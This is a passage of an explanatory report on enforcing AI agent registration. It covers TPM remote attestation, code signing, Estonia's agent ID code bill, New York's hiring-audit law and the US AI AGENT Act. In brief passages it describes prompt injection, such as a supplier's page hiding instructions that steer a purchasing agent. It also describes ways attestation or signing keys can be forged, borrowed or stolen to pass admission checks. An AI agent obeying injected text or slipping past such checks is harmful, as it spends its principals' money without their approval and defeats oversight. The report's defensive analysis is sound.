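# Can hardware attestation and code signing make AI agent registration enforceable?

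## What registration, signing and attestation each establish

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using accounts, with limited human direction. An agent register is a maintained list that links each agent to an identifier and to a person or organisation answerable for it. Like registers of companies, cars and aircraft, it lets people look up who is responsible when something goes wrong. An unregistered agent, meaning one that runs without an entry in the register that applies to it, works just as well as a registered one until it reaches an admission check, the point where a machine, network, account or service refuses agents that lack proof of registration. Whether anyone can enforce registration depends on where these checks sit and how well they distinguish registered agents from unregistered ones. Signed software,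 security chips and processors with protected memory are the main technical means available for telling them apart.

Companies now run agents in large numbers, which makes the question practical, but their controls have not kept up. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion are scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers in which over half said that their AI could act on its own and 87 percent pointed to a gap in approval and control. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9 percent of organisations give agents their own identity, while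 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys, the strings a program presents to access an online service. If ten agents share one key, the log of a bad transaction shows which key was used but not which agent used it.

Estonia's government has proposed a code that would tie an AI agent to a person in a shared register, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that no existing digital identity scheme yet verifies an AI agent or binds its conduct to the authority of the person or organisation behind it. The paper predicts that registration will run through private or accredited registries until governments extend those schemes to agents.

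### A purchasing agent on an office laptop

Suppose a firm runs a purchasing agent on an office laptop. The agent reads stock levels, compares suppliers' prices and places orders through the firm's accounts. An outside vendor wrote the program, the AI model it uses runs on the vendor's servers, and the firm's head of purchasing is responsible for what the agent buys.

Registration gives an agent an identifier and names the party answerable for it, so a supplier who receives an order from the agent can find out whom to contact. The entry's reliability depends on what the registrar checked, which varies between published designs. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), a design tested on an Alibaba Cloud agent platform, the registry confirms that the applicant controls an internet domain name. It then binds the agent's identity to a public key, version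 information and certificates, and logs evidence of the registration. In *MAGIQ* (2026), the user names the agent, supplies its device's name, network address and port, and signs the agent's key before the provider enters it in the registry. A domain name can be traced to its holder, and the device name is supplied by the user, so a reader of either register would still want separate evidence about the machine.

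An identifier is also easy to copy. Any program can put the purchasing agent's number on an order form, just as anyone can write down another firm's company number. Cryptographic keys address this by letting a holder sign with a secret private key, while anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of the corporate entities through which agents would do business, with each entity's public keys on file. An agent would present a credential signed with a matching private key, and the other side would check it against the registry in milliseconds.

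Code signing uses the same mathematics to attach a cryptographic signature to a program, so that others can check who signed it and that it has not changed since. The vendor runs the file through a hash function H, which turns a file of any length into a short digest of fixed length. Changing a single byte gives a different digest, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same digest. The vendor signs the digest with its private key and ships the signature with the program. The laptop computes its own digest of the file it received and uses the vendor's public key to check it against the signature.

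A certificate is a signed statement from an organisation called a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a given name. The authority's own key has a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root key that the laptop already holds. Browsers check websites through the same kind of chain, and *How to Count AIs* cites this as evidence that such checks work at global scale.

By verifying the signature, the firm learns who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature is identical on every copy the vendor sells, so it cannot show that this firm registered this copy. A valid signature on a file on disk also does not show that this file is the one running. If somebody tampered with the program on the vendor's build machines before the vendor signed it, the signature is still valid. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which build process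 produced a software package. It covers the build step before signing, but it too depends on the integrity of the process that issues it.

Remote attestation provides evidence about the machine. Before software runs, the computer records a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of that software or its configuration. In remote attestation, the computer reports these measurements, signed with a hardware-protected key, to someone elsewhere who checks them. In most PCs and servers, a security component called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) holds the keys and records the measurements. If the laptop has a TPM, the firm's network could establish that a particular machine started with particular firmware and a particular operating system. If the operating system keeps measuring programs as they start, the report can also show that this machine launched the purchasing agent, and which version.

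Registration, signing and attestation do not predict what the purchasing agent will order. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so proof of an agent's identity does not guarantee its conduct. They add that an attacker can manipulate an agent through the text it reads, without changing the model. A supplier's web page might carry hidden instructions that steer the agent towards that supplier, and the register entry, signature and attestation would all remain valid. Here the model also runs on the vendor's servers, which the laptop's TPM does not measure, so the vendor could replace the model without changing the laptop's report.

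### How a machine reports what it loaded

Measured boot is the procedure behind the attestation report. Each stage of start-up hashes the next stage before handing control to it: the firmware measures the loader, the loader measures the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel may go on to measure programs. The hashes go into the TPM's Platform Configuration Registers, or PCRs, which software cannot simply write to. It can only "extend" them. Microsoft's *PCR banks on TPM 2.0 devices* gives the rule, which in plain words is

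new register value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where ‖ means placing one string directly after the other. Real machines spread the measurements over several registers, but one is enough to see how it works. From a starting value r₀, the loader, the kernel and the agent with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃ produce

r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ m₁), r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂), r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ m₃).

The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. If someone alters the kernel, the loader hashes the altered version before starting it, so the register already differs from the expected value when the kernel takes control. To hide the change, the kernel would need a further input x for which H(r₂ ‖ x) equals the value the checker expects, and a secure hash function makes such an input infeasible to find. The kernel also cannot reset the register, because the first sixteen registers return to their starting value only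 when the TPM resets.

*RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes how a remote checker reads the registers of network equipment such as routers; the same mechanism works for laptops. The checker sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The TPM returns a "quote", which contains the register values and the nonce and is signed with an attestation key, the private key that signs attestation reports. The machine also sends a log of each thing it measured. The checker recomputes the chain of hashes from the log, compares the result with the signed register values, and then compares the individual log entries with known-good values. A wrong signature, an old nonce, a log that does not match the signed register values or an unfamiliar entry is each a reason to distrust the machine. The log needs no signature because the checker tests it against the signed register values.

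Attestation has limits even when every part works. Nothing measures the code that makes the first measurement, so everyone who relies on the result has to trust that code. Fedorkow and colleagues' specification also excludes continuous checking of memory while the machine runs. A quote records what software the machine loaded but not what later happened to it in memory.

Who checks the evidence matters as much as the arithmetic. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes the remote attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, and separates three roles. The attester, the laptop in the example, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, which are known-good measurements, and with endorsements, in which typically a manufacturer vouches for its hardware.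 The relying party is the service or organisation that decides, on the evidence shown, whether to admit the agent. The office network might be one relying party and a supplier's ordering site another.

The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the laptop sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to each relying party. In the background-check model, the laptop gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. A purchasing agent with fifty suppliers would be easier to run on the passport model, since the laptop could show them all the same signed result and no supplier would have to forward evidence. The drawback is that a result from nine in the morning may still appear valid at three in the afternoon, after somebody has changed the machine.

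Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tries to apply TPM attestation to agents. A signed log of an agent's actions comes from the same software whose honesty is in doubt, so the signature shows which key signed the log but not what was running. Sokolov therefore bound the hash of an action's recorded outcome, along with a nonce, into a TPM quote, and reserved one register for a value standing in for the AI model. A correct and fresh quote passed. Changing the model value produced a mismatch, replaying an old quote failed on the nonce, and a forged outcome failed against a genuine quote. The test used a software emulation of a TPM and a made-up action log, so it is evidence that the parts work together but does not test how well real chips resist an attacker. Sokolov acknowledges that hardware shifts trust to the chip maker's endorsements and the verifier's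 independence, and that many deployments do not measure the model at all.

### Four conditions for enforcement

A register constrains people who would rather stay off it only if four things hold together:

1. Every agent must meet an admission check.
2. The proof it shows there must be tied to a register entry.
3. That proof must be hard to forge or borrow.
4. Refusal and revocation must happen in practice.

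Diagrams of attestation include an admission check, but the services an agent uses may not have one. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a router, switch or access point that admits only machines with acceptable evidence. An office network can work this way, but a supplier's website usually does not, and a purchasing agent may log in there with the same password as the person it works for. Daily Baltic reports that users may give agents their credit card details to make purchases, and a shop that receives a valid card number has no obvious reason to check the register.

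A missing link between the proof and a register entry is harder to notice. Attestation establishes that a machine is in a known state, not that it is registered. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that may want to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Even a perfect report that a laptop is running version 3.2 of a well-known purchasing agent fits thousands of laptops, registered or not. The register and the proof must therefore both contain something specific to this agent or machine, such as a public key whose private half is stored in the laptop's TPM. Otsuka and colleagues note that people can run the same model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in many places at once, so without a link to hardware, nothing ties an identity to a single running instance.

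Attestation evidence can be forged or borrowed. Anyone with a copy of an attestation key can forge reports of anything, including software that never ran, so Birkholz and colleagues treat protecting these keys, in the device and in the factory, as a basic requirement. Borrowing misuses genuine evidence without copying a key. One form is replaying an old report, which the nonce guards against. Fedorkow and colleagues describe another, in which a compromised device with a valid identity presents a healthy device's quote as its own. Their remedy is to give the certificates for the identity key and the attestation key the same serial number and the same manufacturer's signature, so that a mismatch shows. They have no such cryptographic remedy for a stolen TPM fitted into a counterfeit device, which may then be indistinguishable from the real one, so they recommend physical protection.

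Enforcement also depends on someone refusing agents that fail the checks. Revocation means declaring a key, certificate or registration no longer valid so that later checks fail, but this works only if the checker has the current list and acts on it. Birkholz and colleagues start from the position that a relying party does not accept an attester until it has seen a good result, which would mean that when the verifier is down, the firm cannot order anything until service returns. There will be pressure to let known agents through in the meantime, and any unregistered agent that looks like a known one will get through as well. Short expiry times on attestation results reduce the delay between revocation and refusal, but they increase traffic and dependence on the verifier. They cannot eliminate the delay, since a machine's state may change the moment after it reports.

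Such a system is also hard to run day to day. If a vendor updates an agent every week, the check needs a new reference value every week. If the value comes late, the check rejects the firm's own registered agent, and an administrator will be tempted to loosen the rule so that work can continue.

### Managed, rented and privately owned machines

How far the four conditions can hold depends largely on who controls the computer. On machines that an organisation manages, such as office laptops, the administrator can decide which signatures the operating system accepts, enrol each TPM, keep a list of agents and cut off a machine that fails. The administrator also knows which devices the organisation owns and can endorse only those, as Birkholz and colleagues advise. The threat here is typically an employee who installs an agent without asking, and who may lack the rights to change the laptop's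 settings.

A provider that rents out machines owns the hardware, knows who pays, and can close an account, but the customer chooses what runs inside the virtual machine, the simulated computer being rented. The provider could make registration a condition of service, but it would need some way to learn whether a given workload is an agent. Confidential computing can make this harder, because it runs the virtual machine in a processor-protected area that the provider cannot read. It may also help, because it can provide attestation, a signed report of the software that started in that area.

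Registration is hardest to enforce on a machine the evader owns. The owner can install any operating system, skip any local check and run unsigned software, and no signature scheme or TPM prevents that. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier might trust a device on its own premises but distrust an identical one in somebody else's hands. Attestation can still have an effect when the owner's agent asks a bank, a shop or a cloud service for something, because the agent has no valid proof to show. Enforcement then depends entirely on those services. An agent that runs its model locally and deals only with sites that never check can stay unregistered indefinitely.

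## Estonia's agent code: a register that rests on law

Estonia is trying to register AI agents by law first and work out the technical checks as it goes. Under the plan, a resident could get a code for software that acts on their behalf, and a shared register would link the code to the resident.

Estonia's 1.3 million people can already get married, consult a doctor and sign papers with a digital ID, as Stan notes in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (2026). But its designers assumed a human user. An agent cannot legally log in or sign for itself, so it usually logs in as its owner, with access to everything the owner can access.

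### From announcement to bill

Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced on 16 June 2026 that he had approved a proposal to make Estonia the first country with digital identities for AI agents, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The idea came from Eesti.ai, an advisory board Michal had set up. The next day, the Estonian Government announced in *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) that it would give "AI ID codes" to agents acting for people, companies or organisations. The codes are meant to limit what an agent can do. For example, an owner might let it only view data, only prepare a document, or make payments up to a set amount.

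Some of the press took this to mean that machines would get rights. Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, published the clearest public correction in August in *Built for Delegation*, which gave personal views, not government policy. Ilves wrote that nobody was aiming to grant agents new rights or legal personhood, and that the plan would extend to software the arrangements Estonians already use to act for one another.

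The draft law went out for comment in October, with 12 days for replies. The minister in charge, Liina Vahtras, holds the economy and industry portfolio and used to run e-Residency, the scheme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in Estonia's Russian-language business paper, describes criticism from practitioners, state agencies and lawyers, while the other ministries did not comment. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and Daily Baltic reports that the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

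The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. It would amend the Public Information Act, which also governs state databases (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). Supporters called the plan a bold step, while critics called it a PR stunt (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026).

After cabinet approval, the code still has to pass three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, to become law. The next general election is in March 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse, so parliament has less than four months from the cabinet's decision to pass this one.

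### What the register would hold

Estonian digital identity has two layers, a personal code and a credential, and both are needed to understand the plan. Every resident has an eleven-digit code, the *isikukood*. State registries, banks, pharmacies and schools file their records under it and use it to identify the same person when they exchange data. The code is not secret, and Ilves calls it an address, not a lock. It appears on invoices and class lists, but a stranger who learns it can't log in or sign with it alone. Doing so also takes a credential, which can be the ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, each with its own keys and PINs.

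Estonians also formally authorize each other to act on their behalf. An accountant files a company's tax return under her own login, with rights the company gave her. The tax board's system can then distinguish her from the owner, and it has a record of what she may do and when her authority ends. If an AI agent does the same job with the owner's login, the system identifies it as the owner.

In the design Ilves describes, a person requests a second code for a software agent. It has the same format as the first but comes from a visibly different series (the working assumption was codes beginning with 9). A separate register holds the code and binds it to its owner, who then attaches powers to it as they would for an accountant.

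It is less clear whether an entry stands for one agent or all of a person's agents. Ilves describes the code as an identity for a person's machines in general, so a single code would cover someone running dozens of agents in dozens of versions on one day. According to Daily Baltic, the original plan allowed several agents per person and let companies register too, but the government narrowed it in the October draft so that at first only individuals can register, with one agent each. Ministers would then see how the system works before going further.

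The two readings produce different registers. If the code stands for one agent, a person who runs five agents can register only one. If it stands for all of a person's software, the entry identifies the owner but not the agent. Shared API keys have the same problem. Identifying the owner may be enough for a court, but an engineer who wants to stop one misbehaving program also needs to know which one it is.

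Leaving out companies has a larger effect on the kind of agent most likely to spend money. The purchasing agent in the earlier example buys for a firm, which could not register it in the first phase. The head of purchasing could perhaps use a personal code, but that would tie the firm's orders to a private individual.

Registration appears to be voluntary. Teige describes a bill to "let people register" a code, and Daily Baltic uses the same verb. Neither the government's June statement nor Daily Baltic's account of the draft mentions a duty to register, a fine for running an agent without a code, or a requirement that services refuse such an agent. On that evidence, an agent without a code would keep using its owner's login, as agents do today.

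A service that receives an agent code would learn that software is acting and on whose behalf. With the mandates that Ilves describes, it could also look up what the owner allows. It would not learn which program is running, which model drives it or what machine it runs on. A resident could register an agent, replace it with a program from a different vendor the next day, and still present the same code.

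### Cybernetica's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, the company called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, and warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous. It recommended that ministries withhold approval.

Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, told the public broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. He said the agent would also have to log in and sign with credentials about as strong as the ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. Ansper warned that an agent with weaker security and broad authority from its owner could lower overall security.

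A thief who wants to move money out of an Estonian's account today needs the victim's ID card and its PIN, or the equivalent on the victim's phone. The private keys are stored in a chip, and the owner types the PIN. An agent working unattended has nobody to type a PIN, so its designers have to store the secret somewhere the software can reach it. If that place is an ordinary file on a laptop, a thief can copy the file and no longer needs the card.

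Ansper's warning depends on weak security and broad authority together. The government's June examples deal with authority. A stolen agent key that can only view bus tickets does little harm, and one that can make payments of up to 50 euros limits the loss to 50 euros at a time. A design could also let the agent prepare a payment and the owner sign it with their card, so that the agent never needs signing power. This answers much of the objection, but the agent could then no longer finish the job while the owner does something else, which is part of what people want from an agent. Narrow limits also work only if owners set them, and people who already hand over credit card details for convenience may well grant every permission.

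Cybernetica's technology underlies Smart-ID, so the company would benefit from demand for stronger credentials, but its point about easier ways to get in still holds.

Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give AI agents identities of their own. This is a retreat from June, when the government's headline referred to digital identities for AI agents, and it removes the worry about legal personhood. It does not answer Ansper, because a service can rely on the distinction only if it can authenticate that the code is being presented by the owner's software.

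Voluntary marking also poses a problem for the reply. A service that receives a login with an agent code can tell that software is acting, but a login with an ordinary personal code could come from a person or from an agent whose owner never registered it. The bill's stated aim is to make it possible to tell clearly whether a person or an agent performed an action, and the code achieves this only for owners who choose to use it.

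### What happened to a duty without a check in New York

New York City's experience with hiring software gives some indication of how many people would comply if parliament later made registration compulsory but still left out the technical check.

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that score or screen candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. No technical barrier stops an employer from running an unaudited tool.

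For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices from 13, both under 5 percent.

The figures do not show that some 95 percent of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, the tool's score must, roughly, be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or override the human decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the test. An employer that uses no such tool, or whose recruiters treat the score as a minor hint, can lawfully publish nothing. From outside, it looks the same as an employer that publishes nothing in breach of the law. A missing audit report therefore does not show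 whether the employer complied, and the study takes its title from this result.

The published reports may also come disproportionately from tools with good results. Nearly all showed impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a figure below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern, since a company with a low ratio has an incentive to conclude that the law does not cover its tool.

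A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), had better access and found more. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had received two complaints in two years. When it reviewed 32 companies, it identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The same question of scope applies to those cases, so they may not all be violations. Still, with a gap this large, the low number of recorded violations is a poor measure of how many there were.

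The comparison with agents is imperfect. Employers are easier to check because they have names, addresses and public careers pages, whereas an agent may run on a laptop at home. That would make compliance with a bare duty to register agents lower than in New York. But a bias audit costs money and can produce evidence for a lawsuit, while an Estonian code would presumably be cheap and useful to its owner, which would make compliance higher. There is no good evidence on how the two effects balance. The problem that carries over most directly is that a missing disclosure is hard to interpret. An Estonian service that sees no agent code is in much the same position as the students who found no audit report.

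### Is a register worth having without enforcement?

The case for an agent code rests mainly on owners who want to cooperate. At present, an owner who wants to limit an agent often cannot, because the agent logs in as the owner and gets full access. A code with its own powers is a better option than sharing a password. If enough owners take it for that reason, most of the ordinary trouble that agents cause (a duplicate application, the wrong flight, a form sent to the wrong office) would be linked to a name, and nobody would have to prove afterwards that a machine did it.

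Estonians are also used to signing digitally and delegating tasks. Ilves puts the number of legally binding digital signatures at over 100 million a year, and the tax board alone offers more than 190 separate permissions that a taxpayer can grant. People who already delegate to accountants may find it natural to delegate to software. Checks can be added to a register once it exists, but a service that wants to check registration today has nothing to check against.

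The argument against the register is that it would miss the agents people worry about most, since someone using an agent for fraud will not ask the state for a code. If officials and shops come to treat the code as a sign of safety, they may also assume that agents always identify themselves, and so check traffic without a code less carefully. The New York case is also a reason for caution about statistics. A minister could truthfully report that no registered agent had caused serious harm, but that would be weak evidence about agents in general.

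On balance, the arguments for the code support it well as a delegation system but only weakly as an enforcement system. This is not necessarily a reason to reject the bill, since most of Estonia's stated aims concern delegation. But Деловые ведомости's summary of the bill's purpose also promises "safe" agent actions, and something other than the register has to provide that safety.

### The four conditions in Estonia

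Of the four conditions for enforcement, the scheme is weakest on the first, that every agent must face an admission check. Estonia is better placed than most countries to impose such checks because its banks and public services already require a strong login, so an unregistered agent needs a human to log in with a card or phone. Once the owner has logged in, though, an agent in the owner's browser can continue the session, and the service has no routine way to detect it.

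*Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), describes a €1 million project to establish how a public service can verify whom an agent represents and what it may do. The project treats looking up information, taking an action and obtaining a signature as separate permissions. It began in May 2026 and runs to April 2028, and RIA has left the detailed architecture open until analysis and testing are further along. If parliament passes the bill this winter, residents could hold codes well before public services have a common way to check them. The project does not cover private shops or websites abroad.

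The scheme does better on tying the proof to a register entry, because its first phase would create a code in a state register, bound to one person. But the code is only a number, and if it resembles the *isikukood*, it will appear on invoices and so won't be secret. A key has to be tied to the entry, and the bill's critics were asking about this.

How hard the proof is to forge or borrow therefore depends on decisions that come after the law. A credential as strong as the ID card would make forgery difficult, but it would not prevent borrowing, because the design allows owners to let any software they like act through the code. Nothing in the design would distinguish the registered agent from a substitute with the same key, whether the owner or an intruder installed it. Remote attestation could help tell them apart, but the published descriptions of the code do not mention it.

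A single national register can revoke an agent's code in one place, and RIA's principles include the power to withdraw permissions and so block further actions under them. But an agent that has lost its code can go back to using its owner's personal login, as it did before the register existed. To keep it out, the state would have to suspend the owner's digital identity, which in Estonia would also cut them off from signing documents and from much of their dealings with their bank and doctor.

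## The US AI AGENT Act: registration in exchange for access to platforms

In Estonia an owner could get a code for an agent, but no service would have to ask for it. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would give agent providers a reason to register. It would require the largest online platforms to open an interface to outside AI agents, and only providers registered with a federal agency would have a right to use it.

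Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act for comment on 29 June 2026 (Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The name stands for "Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer". Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, with no other sponsor listed, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The main parts of the introduced version, as described by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), match those of the June draft. The firm reported the bill as pending in committee. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

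The bill is mainly a competition measure. In a floor speech published by his office, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), Warner argued that a few dominant technology companies had become gatekeepers and that, as agents increasingly act for Americans online, Americans should decide which services they use. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) compares the bill to the 1968 Carterfone decision, in which the US telecommunications regulator made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network. Goodman also traces the bill to a 2019 bill in which Warner tried to make social media platforms work with outside services.

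The register is meant to give platforms some protection from the outside software they must admit. Warner's office says in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* that registration is intended to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. It gives the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app through which Facebook users' data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

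### Who would register

Section 2(3) of the draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The definition does not require an AI model, so a script that reorders printer ink would qualify. Under section 2(7), a large online platform is one that has had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Users could appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings on these platforms "on the same terms as a user". Section 3(j) gives the agent no more access than its user has.

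The bill would probably cover the purchasing agent from the earlier example on some sites. Section 3(a) gives "each end user" the right to appoint an agent, and in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) Warner's office counts both individuals and businesses among the intended customers. The firm could therefore send its agent to a marketplace the size of Amazon. Most of its specialist suppliers would have far fewer than 50 million customers, so the bill would not require them to admit the agent or to check whether anyone had registered it.

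Section 3(d)(1) makes a provider's registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, a condition of using a platform's interface. A provider is any entity that "operates or offers" such an agent. Nothing in this section requires an entry for each agent, although Warner's office calls the result a registry of AI agents. A vendor with forty agents could apparently register once, so the registry would identify the vendor but not the individual agents.

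Section 2(4)(B) also treats people who run an agent only for themselves as providers. A hobbyist who wrote a shopping script would have to register with a federal agency before the script could use a large platform's interface.

Registering could be easy, because the FTC may let providers do so by "self-attestation", declaring that they meet the terms. The FTC or a recognised certifier then has up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft requires providers to register before they use an interface, but does not expressly require them to wait for the evaluation. On a plain reading, an agent could operate for about six months before anyone checked its provider's claims, unless the FTC's rules closed the gap.

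The certifiers would be independent bodies that publish standards at least as strict as the draft's duties and periodically assess agents against them. A certified provider would be presumed to comply unless a challenger produced evidence to the contrary. Under section 3(d)(4)(C), the FTC may not recognise a certifier that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. A certifier could still earn all its income from providers seeking certification, as long as no single provider supplied most of it.

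### Duties and removal

When an agent acts for a user, section 3(g) imposes duties like those of a trustee. The agent must protect the user's data and may not use it for advertising or profiling. It must follow the user's directions and "reasonable expectations", and it must not benefit itself at the user's expense. It must also keep real-time records of its actions and may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. No contract or consent form can waive these duties.

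The FTC would write the rules for removing a provider from the register, but the draft is unclear about how many violations removal would require. Section 3(e)(2) appears to allow removal after a single violation by a single agent. But Section 3(g)(2) attributes an agent's violations to its provider when there is "a pattern or practice" of them, and the explanation from Senator Mark Warner's office refers to repeat violations.

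Removal would cut off all of a provider's agents at once, including those that had done nothing wrong, so the FTC might hesitate to use it against a company with millions of users. Fines are an alternative, and section 4(f)(2)(D) would make them substantial by counting each affected user as a separate violation.

### What a platform may do to an unregistered agent

A New York City employer that ignores the audit law for hiring software can keep using the software until somebody complains or an inspector looks. Under Warner's bill, access to the platform would be the reward for registering. The platform would check for registration, so an unregistered provider could lose access without any official having to find it.

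Section 3(f) lists three situations in which a platform "may revoke or deny access", and section 3(h) adds rules on security and heavy use. The protections for providers differ from case to case:

| Situation | What the platform may do | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Provider has not registered | Deny access | No specific protection |
| Agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity | Revoke or deny access | No specific protection |
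| User has withdrawn consent | Revoke or deny access | No specific protection |
| Agent fails the platform's filed security or privacy standards | Deny access | A notice of reasons, a public report to the FTC, 14 days to comply and an appeal |
| Agent makes too many requests | Charge a fee or limit use | Charges in proportion to cost and risk, with FTC review |

The draft puts the 14-day period in brackets, which marks it as provisional. The reports and appeals apply to refusals on security or privacy grounds, so a platform that turned away an unregistered agent would not have to report the refusal or give the provider time to comply. According to Biometric Update, the legislation would not require platforms to admit every automated service that seeks access.

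The word "may" permits platforms to refuse unregistered agents but does not require them to. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the FTC could remove a provider from its list but could not bar platforms from dealing with one that does not meet the requirements. The legal duty is on the provider, which would break section 3(d)(1) if it used the interface without registering. The FTC could then pursue it as it does companies that break its consumer protection rules.

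Some platforms have more reason to use this power than others. One that sells its own shopping assistant has a reason to keep rivals out, and much of section 3(h) is meant to prevent that. Such a platform would have to offer competing agents functionally equivalent access and give notice before changing the interface. The FTC could also overturn a security refusal that was "arbitrary, capricious, or not supported" by the provider's submission. A marketplace without an assistant earns money on each sale whichever agent places the order, so it has less reason to turn a customer's agent away. The draft has several remedies for platforms that refuse too many agents but no specific penalty for those that admit unregistered ones.

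### How a platform could recognise a registered agent

Section 3(c) directs the FTC to write rules that make a request on a user's behalf "a verifiable request" and let the user withdraw permission. CyberScoop describes this as a duty on providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The draft does not explicitly impose this duty, but a platform would need some link of this kind to know whose account the agent may use.

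The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify open protocols, or publish model standards where none exist. These would cover checking an agent's identity and registration status, granting limited and revocable permissions, telling platforms at once when permission is withdrawn, and keeping auditable records of what agents do. Davis Wright Tremaine expects NIST might draw on work by the Internet Engineering Task Force and IEEE. Platforms would have to give competing providers documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline, so some platforms might design their own checks first and have to change them later.

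Signing each web request is one way to make the check work. The provider would file a public key with its registration, and whenever its agent contacted a platform, the agent's software would compute

signature = Sign(private key, H(platform ‖ action ‖ time ‖ key identifier))

and send the signature with the request. The platform would use the key identifier to find the register entry and check the signature against the public key on file. It would refuse a request whose signature failed, whose time was too old or whose key belonged to a provider that the FTC had removed.

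Signing the action prevents someone who intercepts an order for one printer from changing it to a hundred. Signing the platform's name prevents a dishonest shop from forwarding a request to another shop. Signing the time limits how long a recorded request remains usable, and adding a nonce would prevent replays within that period.

The customer's permission needs separate proof, because the provider's signature only shows which provider sent the request. A customer could log in to the platform and approve, for example, orders of up to $200 until the end of the month. The platform would store that approval alongside the provider's key and accept an order only if it matched both. If the customer withdrew the approval, the platform could block that agent without affecting the provider's other customers.

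The draft does not expressly include filing a public key as part of registration. The FTC or NIST would have to add this, because without it a platform could not match a signature to a register entry.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature made with a provider's key shows that someone holding the key signed the request. If the provider's agents share that key, the platform cannot tell them apart. Separate keys would help, but the platform would still have to rely on the provider to assign them correctly.

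As with Estonia's agents, a thief could copy a key kept in an ordinary file, while keys stored in security chips are harder to copy. A registered provider could also sign requests for unregistered software, either for a fee or because an intruder had broken into its systems, and the platform would see a valid signature in both cases. Contracts and audits might catch a provider that sells this service, but checking signatures would not.

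An agent with a valid signature can still be manipulated through the text it reads. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that dishonest sellers may use such text to trigger unauthorised purchases.

The most serious limitation is that unsigned requests are as ambiguous as Estonian logins without an agent code. A person shopping in an ordinary browser does not sign requests with a provider's key, so a platform that refused all unsigned requests would turn away its human customers.

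### Agents that come in as their users

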